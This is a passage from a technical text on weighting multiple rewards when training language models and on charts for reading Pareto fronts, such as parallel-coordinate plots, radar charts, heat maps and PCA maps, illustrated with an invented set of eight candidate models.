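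The last two columns of the AIME results come from the conditioned version, in which a short answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. A developer conditions reward k on reward l by keeping rₖ when rₗ reaches a threshold t and setting it to 0 otherwise. For example, a model could earn a helpfulness reward only for answers above a set level of harmlessness. In the mathematics experiment, conditioning meant that training no longer rewarded shorter answers to problems that the model always failed.

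Under this rule, the share of overlong answers rose each time the length weight fell, on both AIME and MATH and with both algorithms. The direction of the effect became more predictable, but its size did not. Under GDPO, the first reduction raised the share on AIME from 12.3% to 31.9%, and the next two together added less than one percentage point. GRPO responded more evenly, but GDPO was more accurate and gave fewer overlong answers at every weight. The conditioned reward also raised GDPO's average accuracy over five sets of problems, from between 68.6% and 69.3% with the ordinary reward to between 70.4% and 71.2%.

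Liu and colleagues plot these results against the length weight. This kind of chart has the weight on one axis and a score on the other, with a separate line or panel for each score. It shows how each score changes with the weight, whereas a chart of the Pareto front shows which outcomes are available but not which weights led to them. A flat stretch means the developer can change the weight without much effect, a steep stretch means a small error in the weight matters, and a zigzag suggests noise. Each chart varies one weight and holds the others fixed, so with four objectives, a line that is flat at one setting of the other weights could be steep at another.

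Conditioning has a side effect, because it makes the rewards rise and fall together. Olaleye and colleagues show that for normalised rewards, the covariance between the weighted sum and reward k is

wₖ + Σⱼ wⱼ·ρⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over the other rewards and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between rewards j and k. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and its correlation with the length reward is 0.6 (an invented figure). Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.25 then lowers this covariance from 1.6 to 0.85, or by about half instead of three-quarters.

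Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the correlation before adding the rewards, but their correction can make a positive weight negative in effect. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this happens once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, the correlation was about 0.98 and the effective weights were 2.94 and −2.01. Training therefore penalised the format reward, which the developer had given a small positive weight, and that reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

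### When a small change in weights swaps the winner

Even when the weights act exactly as intended, a small change in them can shift the outcome abruptly. In the invented example, D and E tie at 77.0 when all four weights are 0.25. Moving 0.01 of weight from harmlessness to helpfulness puts D first, and moving 0.01 the other way puts E first. E scores lower than D on helpfulness (66 against 74) and capability (70 against 74), but higher on harmlessness (88 against 82) and honesty (84 against 78). Changing two weights by 0.02 each can therefore change helpfulness by 8 points.

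The next table follows the same line further. Honesty and capability keep weights of 0.25 each, and helpfulness and harmlessness share the remaining 0.5.

| Helpfulness weight | Winner (invented) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.091 | F | 60 | 93 |
| 0.091 to 0.250 | E | 66 | 88 |
| 0.250 to 0.268 | D | 74 | 82 |
| 0.268 to 0.353 | C | 80 | 74 |
| 0.353 to 0.5 | A | 90 | 55 |

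A plot of each score against the weight looks like a staircase. E wins over a range of weights nearly nine times as wide as D's because of where the neighbouring candidates lie, not because E is a better model. A developer who tried weights in steps of 0.05 would see D only at the weight where it exactly ties with another candidate.

The full set of weights that select a model is its region of winning weights. Write v_X for the score vector of model X, and w·v_X for its weighted sum. D wins, possibly in a tie, when

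w·(v_D − v_X) ≥ 0 for every rival X.

Each rival contributes one inequality. For E, the difference v_D − v_E is (8, −6, −6, 4), so D beats E when eight times the helpfulness weight plus four times the capability weight exceeds six times the sum of the other two. With weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, in the order of the original table, the comparison gives 2.4 − 1.8 − 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.2. The margins over all seven rivals are:

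| Rival | A | B | C | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's lead in points | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

All are positive, so these weights select D, but its lead over E is slim. If E had scored 85 on honesty instead of 84, the two would have tied, and a one-point difference could easily be noise in the test.

Each inequality is linear, so the region is convex and has flat sides. If two sets of weights both select D, so does any average of them. The region may be empty, as it is for B, which no positive weights select.

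A new training run with weights near the tie could produce a model between D and E, if training can reach one. The staircase would then have more, smaller steps.

### Changing the weights during training

If the effect of a weight depends on how much the model has already learned, a fixed weight may be too large at one stage of training and too small at another. The simplest solution is to change the weight on a schedule. For example, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses GDPO and increases the weight of one reward during training.

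In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two methods that use training results to adjust the reward weights. They test the methods mainly with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. The three objectives are accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

The first method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by

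0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds to the front found so far. The factor is 0.5 if the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, average accuracy along the front rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.832 to 0.825. The gains under GRPO are hard to explain, because the factor is the same for every answer in a training step. Dividing by the standard deviation should cancel it, which leaves chance or some detail of the implementation.

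The second method starts from equal weights and changes them at every step:

wᵢ ← wᵢ·exp(η·Iᵢ/μ), after which all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

Here η and μ control the speed of the change. Iᵢ is the inner product of objective i's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. It is large when the model can still improve a lot on that objective and when doing so also helps the others. The table compares this method with three fixed settings under GRPO and two other reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each cell gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the front.

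| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, accuracy-focused | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.764 / 1375 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 1100 / 0.905 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.760 / 1336 / 0.850 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 |
| Fixed, efficiency-focused | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Changing during training | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

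Changing the weights produced shorter and clearer answers under all three algorithms. Accuracy improved only under REINFORCE, and under RLOO the efficiency-focused setting was more accurate. The method also reached its front about six steps sooner on average, out of 60 to 70. Lu and colleagues point out that a better average over a front doesn't prove that its models dominate the others, though their plots of the individual models support that claim for GRPO and REINFORCE.

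During training, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, because the model learned conciseness quickly and accuracy took longer. The final weights therefore reflect the course of the training and are little evidence of what the developer values. Lu and colleagues intend this method for cases where nobody has specified a preference, so a developer who has one would need another way to express it.

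### How much the objectives conflict

Normalisation and schedules do not remove a real conflict between objectives. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes this objection to GDPO, which still combines the rewards into one signal before each update, so objectives that require opposite changes to the model can interfere with each other.

Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, link how much the weights matter to how two objectives conflict, and distinguish three cases. If the objectives are aligned, one policy (a trained model's way of behaving) is best for all weights, so the exact weights hardly matter. If the front is a straight line, the two policies at its ends are enough, and the best policy switches from one to the other at a single ratio of weights. If the front bulges outwards, the best policy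 moves through a series of intermediate policies as the weights change.

Zhang and colleagues' measure of conflict, Γ, compares policies by what they do rather than how they score. It uses a small set of K policies whose mixtures cover the best behaviour for every set of weights. For each policy, it measures how far the probabilities of the situations the policy meets and the actions it takes there depart from the average over all K policies. Γ is the largest such departure. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and K − 1 if they have nothing in common. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward lost while learning grows at most with the square root of 1 + Γ.

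The practical proposal is to train several policies at once and use each piece of experience to train only the policy that scores highest on it under the current weights. In a simulated task with two goals, this reduced lost reward by more as the goals moved apart. At separations of 0, 2 and 8, the reduction was 0, 5.77 and 36.03, while Γ was 0, 0.74 and 1.00. From a separation of 2 to 8, the reduction grew about sixfold but Γ rose by only about a third, so Γ is a poor guide to the size of the benefit once the policies barely overlap.

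The gains were modest for language models. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, with about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, on two sets of human-preference data. In four comparisons with a single policy, hypervolume rose from 0.51 to 0.54, 0.46 to 0.48, 0.34 to 0.35 and 0.52 to 0.55. In the third comparison, assigning the experience to policies at random also gave 0.35.

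## Parallel-coordinate plots

A parallel-coordinate plot shows scores on any number of objectives in a flat chart. Each objective has its own vertical axis, the axes stand side by side, and each model is a line that crosses every axis at the height of its score. Adding an objective only requires adding an axis. Alfred Inselberg popularised the chart in the 1980s. *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (Li, Zhen and Yao, 2017) describes it as the dominant display for optimisation problems with more than three objectives.

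### Drawing and reading the plot

Suppose the developer in the invented example draws the axes in the order helpfulness, capability, honesty, harmlessness, each running from 0 at the bottom to 100 at the top. Model A's line starts at 90, falls to 80 and 70, and ends at 55. F's line starts at 60 and climbs through 66 and 82 to 93. H's line stays at 72 for the first two axes, rises to 90 on honesty, and drops to 70. H's honesty is easy to see here, whereas H looked like a mistake on a scatter plot of helpfulness against harmlessness. *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025) also uses this kind of plot because a solution on the front for one pair of objectives may do poorly on another.

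Higher should mean better on every axis. If one axis showed the share of harmful responses, the developer would have to invert it, or a conflict between objectives would look like agreement.

Dominance is easy to spot. C's line lies above G's on all four axes, so the two never cross, whatever the order of the axes. Li and colleagues suggest removing dominated solutions to make the plot clearer, which here means removing G and leaving seven lines.

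Two lines cross between neighbouring axes when one model is better on the left-hand objective and the other is better on the right-hand one. Seven models form 21 pairs, so there can be up to 21 crossings between two axes. Between helpfulness and capability there are none, because the models rank A, B, C, D, H, E, F on both. Between helpfulness and harmlessness there are 19, and only C with H and D with H fail to cross. Many crossings therefore indicate that two objectives conflict, and uncrossed lines indicate that they agree. The count is equivalent to a standard statistic, Kendall's rank correlation, which for c crossings among N pairs without ties is

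τ = 1 − 2c/N.

It is 1 for helpfulness and capability, and −0.81 for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The count can exaggerate a conflict. With only two objectives, the lines of any two undominated models must cross, because otherwise one model would dominate the other. A two-objective front therefore shows every possible crossing, even if a large gain in harmlessness comes with almost no loss of helpfulness. The effect is weaker with four objectives, but putting G back still lowers the share of crossings between helpfulness and harmlessness slightly, from 19 of 21 to 24 of 28. A crossing also counts the same whether the differences behind it are small or large. E and F cross between honesty and harmlessness only because E leads on honesty by 84 to 82, which could be noise.

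On these charts, people judge conflict between objectives (negative correlation) more precisely than agreement (positive correlation). *ReVISit 2* (2025), a paper on software for user studies, repeated an earlier experiment in which participants compared two charts and picked the stronger correlation. The difference between the two correlations shrank by 0.01 after each right answer and grew by 0.03 after each wrong one, so it settled near the smallest difference that people could reliably detect. For parallel-coordinate plots with correlations of about 0.6 in either direction, that difference was 0.10 for negative correlations and 0.19 for positive ones. Scatter plots did better for positive correlations, at 0.12. Each chart showed 100 points, so the results may not apply to a chart of seven models, where a reader can count the crossings.

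### Where the lines meet

The position of a crossing shows how much of one objective the developer gives up for another. Suppose the models' scores on two objectives lie on a straight line in an ordinary scatter plot:

f2 = k·f1 + b

Here f1 is the score on the left axis, f2 is the score on the right axis, and k is the change in f2 for each extra point of f1. Place the axes one unit apart, at horizontal positions 0 and 1. A model that scores x on the left scores k·x + b on the right, so at position t its line has a height of

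(1 − t)·x + t·(k·x + b) = x·(1 − t + t·k) + t·b.

At most positions the height depends on x, so different models are at different heights. But when t = 1/(1 − k), the bracket that multiplies x is zero, and every line has the same height. All the lines therefore meet at the point

(1/(1 − k), b/(1 − k)),

unless k = 1, in which case they never meet. The lines may have to be extended beyond the axes to reach this point.

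| Value of k | Where the lines meet | What the chart looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Between the axes, and midway if k = −1 | Lines cross in an X |
| 0 | On the right axis | Lines run to a single score |
| Between 0 and 1 | To the right of both axes | Uncrossed lines that close up towards the right |
| 1 | Nowhere | Parallel lines |
| Above 1 | To the left of both axes | Uncrossed lines that spread out towards the right |

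Weights & Biases' *How do I use the parallel coordinates chart in wandb*, a guide to a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, gives parallel lines as the sign of a positive correlation. Uncrossed lines are a better sign, because the lines are parallel only when k, the slope of the linear relation between the values on the two axes, is exactly 1.

The scores of any two models lie on a straight line, though those of a whole candidate set rarely do, so the formula applies to each crossing separately. In this example, helpfulness is on the left axis and harmlessness on the right, both from 0 to 100. C scores 10 points lower than A on helpfulness and 19 points higher on harmlessness, so k is −1.9 and their lines cross 0.34 of the way across. E scores 8 points lower than D on helpfulness and only 6 points higher on harmlessness, so k is −0.75 and their lines cross 0.57 of the way across.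 The closer a crossing is to the helpfulness axis, the more harmlessness the developer gains for each point of helpfulness lost.

### The order of the axes

Each axis has at most two neighbours, so a plot of m objectives shows only m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs directly. That is three of the six pairs for four objectives, and nine of the 45 for ten. The table gives the number of crossings among the lines for the seven undominated models under two orders of the axes.

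| Order of the axes | Crossings in each gap, left to right | Total out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, capability, honesty, harmlessness | 0, 18, 5 | 23 |
| Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, capability | 18, 19, 19 | 56 |

Both charts plot the same scores, but the one that starts with helpfulness suggests one serious conflict, and the one that starts with honesty suggests three. A developer who saw only the chart with 23 crossings could easily overlook the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because those axes are at opposite ends and finding the conflict means following each line all the way across.

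Some conflict is visible in any axis order. If neither of two models dominates the other, each leads on at least one objective, so their lines must cross. Seven undominated models form 21 pairs and therefore produce at least 21 crossings in any order. The four axes have 12 possible orders, counting mirror images as one, and these all give between 23 and 56 crossings.

The two orders in the table share no neighbouring pair, so together they show all six pairs. *The Parallel Coordinates Matrix* (Heinrich, Stasko and Weiskopf, 2012) gives a general method for producing such sets of charts. For an even number of objectives n, the method numbers them from 1 to n and treats the numbers as a circle. The first order starts at 1, then moves one place forward, two back, three forward and so on. For four objectives, this gives 1, 2, 4, 3. Adding 1 to every number gives the next order, 2, 3, 1, 4. In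 general, n/2 orders show every pair exactly once. If helpfulness is 1, capability 2, harmlessness 3 and honesty 4, the method produces the two orders in the table, with the honesty-first one reversed. For an odd number of objectives, (n − 1)/2 charts are enough if each chart starts and ends with the same axis.

Some software can order the axes automatically. When no colouring is used, the plotting package gg1d's automatic ordering looks for the order with the fewest crossings. This makes individual lines easier to follow, but in the invented example it would hide the conflict that most concerns the developer. Li and colleagues suggest putting either the most conflicting or the most harmonious objectives side by side, which would produce very different charts. *Parallel Coordinate Order for High-Dimensional Data* (2019) also found that the order depends on the statistic used to choose it.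 With only four objectives, the developer can draw charts in both of the orders Li and colleagues suggest.

### The scale of the axes

Plotting software often stretches each axis so that the worst candidate is at the bottom and the best is at the top. This is min–max scaling, which replaces a score s with

(s − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores of any candidate on that objective. The next table shows what this does to the step from D to E.

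| Objective | Range of the candidates | Change from D to E | Share of a 0–100 axis | Share of a min–max axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 60 to 90 | −8 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Harmlessness | 55 to 93 | +6 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Honesty | 70 to 90 | +6 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Capability | 66 to 80 | −4 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Capability falls by 4 points and harmlessness rises by 6, but after scaling, the fall covers 0.29 of its axis and the rise only 0.16, so the smaller change looks nearly twice as large. A developer who compares the two by eye is treating one point of capability as worth 2.7 points of harmlessness, only because the candidates' scores span 38 points on harmlessness and 14 on capability.

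The scale also depends on which candidates are on the chart. If the developer added a failed training run with a capability score of 40, the capability axis would run from 40 to 80, and the fall from D to E would shrink from 0.29 of the axis to 0.10, even though neither candidate had changed. Conversely, if every candidate scored between 81 and 82 on some objective, that one-point difference would fill the whole axis, even if it were only noise.

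Min–max scaling keeps the models in the same order on each axis, so it doesn't change the number of crossings, but it does move them. Between helpfulness and harmlessness, the crossing of A and C moves from 0.34 to 0.40 of the way across, and that of D and E from 0.57 to 0.63. When all the models lie exactly on a falling line, scaling makes k equal to −1, whatever its original value, and the lines meet midway between the axes. The chart then looks the same whether giving up one point of helpfulness gains half a point of harmlessness or five points.

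Giving every axis the same 0–100 scale shows how large the changes are, but the capability scores then fill only 14% of their axis, and their lines bunch together. A common scale also doesn't make the points equally valuable, since a point on a mathematics test and a point on a harmlessness test measure different things. Reward-model scores may have no fixed range. Whichever scale the developer uses, printing the actual scores at both ends of each axis lets readers check how large a difference is.

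Some important differences are too small to see on either scale. B falls short of a mixture of A and C, so no weighted sum selects it, but each shortfall covers less than 2% of an axis, even after min–max scaling.

### Range, coverage and evenness

Li and colleagues also examined what the plot shows about a whole set of solutions. They ran search algorithms on artificial problems with known fronts, where lower scores are better, and compared the plots with numerical measures of quality.

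The range of the scores is easy to read and sometimes exposes a failed search. On one ten-objective problem, the true front runs from 0 to 1 on each objective, but the solutions from an algorithm called NSGA-II reached about 3.5. Those from another algorithm, GrEA, stayed within that range. On another ten-objective problem, WFG7, both algorithms' solutions covered the correct range, yet NSGA-II scored much worse on a measure of distance from the front. The plot could not show whether most of its solutions had fallen short or only a few had fallen far short. For a language model, nobody knows the true front, so the developer can't even compare ranges, and the plot shows only how the candidates differ from one another.

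Coverage is how much of the front the candidates reach. If no candidate scores within part of an objective's range, the plot shows a clear gap on that axis. Missing combinations of scores are harder to find. Li and colleagues constructed two sets of solutions with identical plots, although one covered the front better and the other contained duplicates.

A smaller invented example shows how this can happen. Each set has two models, with the axes in the order shown.

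| Set | Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | P | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| One | Q | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Two | R | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| Two | S | 60 | 75 | 60 |

In both sets, lines run from 90 and 60 on helpfulness to 75 on honesty, and from there to 90 and 60 on harmlessness. If all the lines have the same colour, the two drawings are identical, even though P and Q involve a trade-off and R dominates S. The lines meet on the honesty axis, so the reader can't tell which line on the left continues as which line on the right. Giving each model its own colour solves the problem. So does swapping the helpfulness and honesty axes, because the lines of P and Q then cross between helpfulness and harmlessness, while those of R and S do not.

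With many objectives, the plot can mislead readers about which algorithm covers the trade-offs better. On WFG7, NSGA-II's lines appeared to cover more than GrEA's, but GrEA scored higher on the Diversity Comparison Indicator, which measures coverage in the full ten-dimensional space. Lines can fill every axis while representing few of the possible combinations of values. Splitting each of the ten axes into a high half and a low half gives 1,024 combinations, and each algorithm kept only 100 solutions. Many of the combinations may be impossible, but the axes don't show which of the possible ones are missing.

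Evenness is even harder to judge. Evenly spaced lines often come from an evenly spread set, but such a set can also produce irregular lines. Li and colleagues compared MOEA/D, an algorithm that searches with a regular grid of weights, with a variant that spaces its solutions by another rule. MOEA/D's lines were tidier because its solutions shared a few values on each objective. On a ten-objective problem, however, the variant's solutions scored as more even on a numerical measure. When a developer has swept the weights in regular steps, a tidy plot therefore does not prove that the candidates are evenly spread.

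### Overplotting

Overplotting means that lines overlap too much for a reader to follow them. With m models, up to m(m − 1)/2 crossings can occur between each pair of neighbouring axes, which is 21 for seven models and 4,950 for 100. A plot of solutions to a reservoir problem in Osika and colleagues' paper is cluttered with only four objectives. Highlighting the best solution for each objective makes a few lines stand out, but Osika and colleagues warn that these extremes may not be the most suitable choices. In the invented example, this would highlight A, F and H but not the more balanced C and D.

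Lines can also overlap exactly when scores take only a few values, such as the number of tests passed out of five. *StorySets* (2025), a method for discrete data, orders the curves to avoid some crossings and leaves spaces between them.

Clutter can create patterns that aren't in the data. *Slope-Dependent Rendering of Parallel Coordinates to Reduce Density Distortion and Ghost Clusters* (Pomerenke, Dennig et al., 2019) traces this to the slope of the lines. If two parallel lines are a distance d apart on the axes and rise at an angle α, the gap between them is only d·cos α, and the length of each line is proportional to 1/cos α. At 60 degrees, the gap is half as wide as between level lines and each line is twice as long, so groups of steep lines look denser than groups of level ones. In a plot of 200 random points, this produces two zigzag bands that look like clusters, which the paper calls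 ghost clusters. Tall, closely spaced axes make the problem worse by making the lines steeper, and min–max scaling can do the same.

Pomerenke and colleagues propose making a line thinner as it gets steeper, by multiplying its width by cos α. This gives every line the same amount of ink but doesn't restore the gaps between lines. Multiplying by cos² α instead nearly removes the ghost clusters but makes level lines too prominent. The team hadn't yet tested the method on readers. Johansson and Forsell (2015) found that only a limited number of the many published variations on the plot had been tested with users.

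Other remedies have limits too. Reordering the axes can reduce the number of steep lines and crossings, but it also changes which conflicts are visible, as the two orders above show. Making the lines transparent shows the ones underneath, but Pomerenke and colleagues point out that the dark spots where many lines cross can look like clusters. Plotting only a sample of the candidates reduces the number of lines but may leave out the model the developer would have chosen. *A grammar of graphics framework for generalized parallel coordinate plots* (2020) lets the user draw small groups of lines on top of large ones, or the reverse, but either choice covers some lines to make others easier to follow.

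Bundling pulls the lines of each cluster together between the axes. In the version that Heinrich, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of a Bundling Technique for Parallel Coordinates*, tested, smooth curves replace the straight lines. If a line would normally pass through height Q midway between two axes, and the centre of its cluster is at height C, the curve passes through

Q′ = (1 − β)·Q + β·C.

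At β = 0 there is no bundling, and at β = 1 every curve in a cluster passes through the same point. Full bundling makes positive and negative correlations harder to tell apart, so the experiment used β = 0.8. Fourteen people estimated correlations and counted clusters on bundled plots and on plots with coloured straight lines. Their correlation estimates tracked the true values equally well on both. For data with seven or nine clusters, their counts tracked the true number better with bundling (a correlation of 0.68, against 0.41 without). But none of the differences was statistically significant, though with so few participants the study could have missed a real one. Bundling also requires someone to have found the clusters already, and it displays them whether or not they are meaningful.

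Brushing reduces clutter by fading or hiding most of the lines. The user drags along an axis to select a range of scores, and the software highlights only the lines that pass through it. According to OptiScope's *Parallel Coordinates*, a guide to software for exploring optimisation results, a user can brush several axes at once, and a line must pass through all the selected ranges to stay highlighted. In the invented example, brushing harmlessness from 70 upwards leaves C, D, E, F and H. Also brushing capability from 72 upwards leaves only C, D and H.

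Orion's *Parallel Coordinates*, a guide to a tool for tuning machine-learning settings, shows why this helps. Many short training runs clutter the whole plot. When the user selects only the runs that lasted 120 epochs (passes through the training data), the plot shows that lower learning rates gave better results and that momentum, another training setting, made little difference. The axes in that example include settings as well as scores, which Weights & Biases also allows. A developer who trained candidates with a weighted sum could therefore add an axis for each reward weight and brush a range of weights to see which scores they led to.

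A brush applies a hard cutoff, so raising the lower limit on harmlessness from 74 to 75 removes C. Brushing also changes the apparent relationship between objectives. Among all seven undominated models, 19 of 21 pairs of lines cross between the helpfulness and harmlessness axes. Among C, D and H, only one of three pairs crosses, so two objectives that conflict across the whole front appear mostly to agree.

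## Other charts and two-dimensional maps

In a parallel-coordinate plot, readers can directly compare only neighbouring pairs of objectives, so developers often draw other charts alongside it. Osika and colleagues list scatter plots of each pair, heat maps and radar charts as common choices. These charts all display every score, whereas a projection compresses each model's scores into one position on a flat map. Readers can easily see which models are similar on the map, but it is hard to tell which are better.

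### Scatter-plot matrices

A scatter-plot matrix is a grid of scatter plots, one for each pair of objectives, so four objectives need six panels. Each panel shows every model's scores on two objectives and the rate at which one trades off against the other.

Each panel plots two objectives and leaves out the rest. H, the most honest model, therefore looks dominated in the three panels without honesty, including the one that plots helpfulness against harmlessness. Only the three panels with honesty show why H is on the front.

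A model can look dominated in every two-objective panel and still be on the Pareto front. Suppose model X scores 70 on each of three objectives. Three rivals each score 80 on two objectives and 50 on the third, and each has a different weak objective. In every panel, one rival beats X with 80 on both objectives, but no rival dominates X because each scores below X on its weak objective.

To confirm that C dominates G, the reader has to find both models in at least two panels that together cover all four objectives. Osika and colleagues warn that following a group of solutions from panel to panel becomes difficult as objectives are added. Labels help with eight models, and software that highlights a selected model in every panel helps with more. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (2019), a survey of such displays, describes the bubble chart, which replaces the separate panels with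 three axes plus the size and colour of each bubble. This chart can show at most five objectives, and readers judge size and colour less precisely than position.

### Radar charts

A radar chart arranges the axes like the spokes of a wheel, with 0 at the centre, and joins each model's scores into a closed shape. If one model dominates another, as C dominates G, its shape encloses the other's, whatever the order of the spokes.

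The area of a shape is much less reliable, although it is what catches the eye. With four spokes, the shape consists of four right-angled triangles, and their areas add up to

½·(r1 + r3)·(r2 + r4),

where r1 to r4 are the scores in order around the wheel. The area depends on which objectives sit opposite each other. After min–max scaling, A scores 1 on helpfulness and capability and 0 on harmlessness and honesty, so it is an extreme case.

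| Order of the spokes | A | C | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, capability, honesty | 0 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Helpfulness, capability, harmlessness, honesty | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the first order, A's two good scores lie opposite each other and its shape collapses into a straight line. In the second, they are adjacent and the shape is a triangle. C also moves from just behind D and H to well ahead of them. If the spokes run from 0 to 100, A's area barely depends on the order (1.06 or 1.09, with each spoke one unit long), but all eight shapes look much alike.

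The area of a radar chart also exaggerates differences, because doubling every score makes the shape four times as large. The chart works best for comparing two or three shortlisted models, when readers look at the corners and ignore the area.

### Heat maps

A heat map is a table with colours in place of numbers. Each row is a model, each column is an objective, and a brighter colour usually means a higher score.

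The order of the rows determines which patterns are visible. Suppose the developer sorts the eight models by helpfulness (A, B, C, G, D, H, E, F) and puts the columns in the order helpfulness, capability, honesty, harmlessness. The first two columns then darken steadily from top to bottom, and the other two mostly brighten. Model H is an exception, with a bright cell for honesty and a dim one for harmlessness. In a random order, these trends would be hard to see.

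*pymoo* (2020), which describes a Python package for multi-objective optimisation, mentions sorting solutions by one objective and using the next to break ties. *moGrams* (Trawiński, Chica and colleagues, 2015) describes two automatic methods from earlier work for ordering rows. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly joins the most similar rows or groups of rows, then places joined groups next to each other. Either group can go on top at each join, so eight rows, which need seven joins, still have 2⁷, or 128, possible orders. Spectral seriation gives similar rows similar numbers, then sorts the rows by number. The same methods can order the columns.

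The colour scale matters as much as the order. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) recommend colour maps in which equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour. Many rainbow scales don't do this, so some small differences look like boundaries. For data with a natural midpoint, they recommend a scale with two colours that fade towards the middle. A developer could set the midpoint at the current model's scores, so that one colour means better and the other worse.

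Scaling the colours raises the same problem as scaling parallel axes. A single scale for all columns leaves little contrast among the capability scores, while a separate scale for each column makes a capability score of 66 look as bad as a harmlessness score of 55. Either way, few readers would notice that C's row is slightly brighter than G's in every column. Printing the scores in the cells solves this for a short list, but not for hundreds of rows.

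### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common projections and the easiest to interpret. The developer first subtracts the average score on each objective from the models' scores. PCA then finds the direction through the four-dimensional space of scores in which the models vary most, and the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most. These two directions are the axes of the map. De Bodt and colleagues note that no other linear projection onto two dimensions preserves more of the variance.

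For the eight invented models, with the scores left in points, the two directions are:

first = −0.57·helpfulness + 0.72·harmlessness + 0.29·honesty − 0.27·capability

second = −0.17·helpfulness − 0.52·harmlessness + 0.83·honesty − 0.15·capability

The first direction runs from A, at −26.0, to F, at 25.7, and represents the main trade-off. The second separates H, at 13.1, from the others, which all lie between −3.6 and 0.2. Together, the two directions account for 98.9% of the variance, so the map preserves the distances well overall. PCA does much worse on data with many independent dimensions. In one example from de Bodt and colleagues, with 3,450 human genotypes, the first two components accounted for only 5.8% of the variance.

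Although the map keeps 98.9% of the variance, it does not show which models dominate others. C is better than G, but the map only shows them less than one point apart, when their score vectors are 3.6 points apart. This is a general problem with projecting a Pareto front. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, and models on a front differ mainly in their trade-offs and much less in overall quality, so the map can lose most of the difference in quality. A new model ten points better than D on all four objectives would appear only 1.7 points from D instead of 20, and a developer could mistake this huge improvement for a near copy of D.

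PCA can shrink the distances between models but never stretch them. Models that are far apart on the map are therefore different, but models that appear close together may be different too. Harmlessness has the largest coefficient in the first PCA direction partly because its scores have the widest range, so min–max scaling would change the map.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) works from the distances directly. In the version given in *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method*, it places the points to minimise

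Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)²,

where dᵢⱼ is the true distance between models i and j, d̂ᵢⱼ is their distance on the map, and the sum runs over all pairs. A variant called Sammon mapping divides each squared error by the true distance, so errors between close models count for more. Both versions ignore dominance too, since a distance is the same in both directions.

### RadViz and self-organising maps

RadViz places the objectives at equal intervals around a circle and pulls each model towards the objectives on which it scores well. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the position of a model is

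(s1·a1 + … + sn·an) / (s1 + … + sn),

where sᵢ is its score on objective i and aᵢ is that objective's position on the circle. A model near one objective is strong on it relative to its other scores. In *pymoo*, lower scores are better, so the reading is reversed and a point near an objective is bad at it.

Because the formula divides by the total, only the proportions between the scores affect a model's position. A model that scores 0.9 on everything and one that scores 0.3 on everything both land in the centre, though the first dominates the second. The order of the objectives around the circle can also make the chart misleading. If helpfulness and capability are opposite each other, A lands in the exact centre, where a reader would expect a balanced model, even though it has the lowest harmlessness and honesty scores in the set.

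Some RadViz variants restore the missing information about overall level. According to *A Comparative Visual Analytics Framework for Evaluating Evolutionary Processes in Multi-objective Optimization* (2023), 3D-RadVis adds a third dimension for the distance from a flat reference surface, and PaletteViz stacks several RadViz plots, each for solutions at a different distance from a central location. The paper also cites Tušar and Filipič, who treat the projection of four objectives as an optimisation problem in which preserving the front's shape, range and distribution are competing aims.

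A self-organising map starts from a grid of cells, each with a made-up score vector. The algorithm takes one model at a time, finds the cell with the most similar scores, and moves the scores of that cell and its neighbours towards the model's. After many rounds, neighbouring cells have similar scores and each model belongs to its best-matching cell. The developer draws one copy of the grid for each objective, coloured by score. If the high-scoring regions for helpfulness and harmlessness are in different places, the two objectives conflict.

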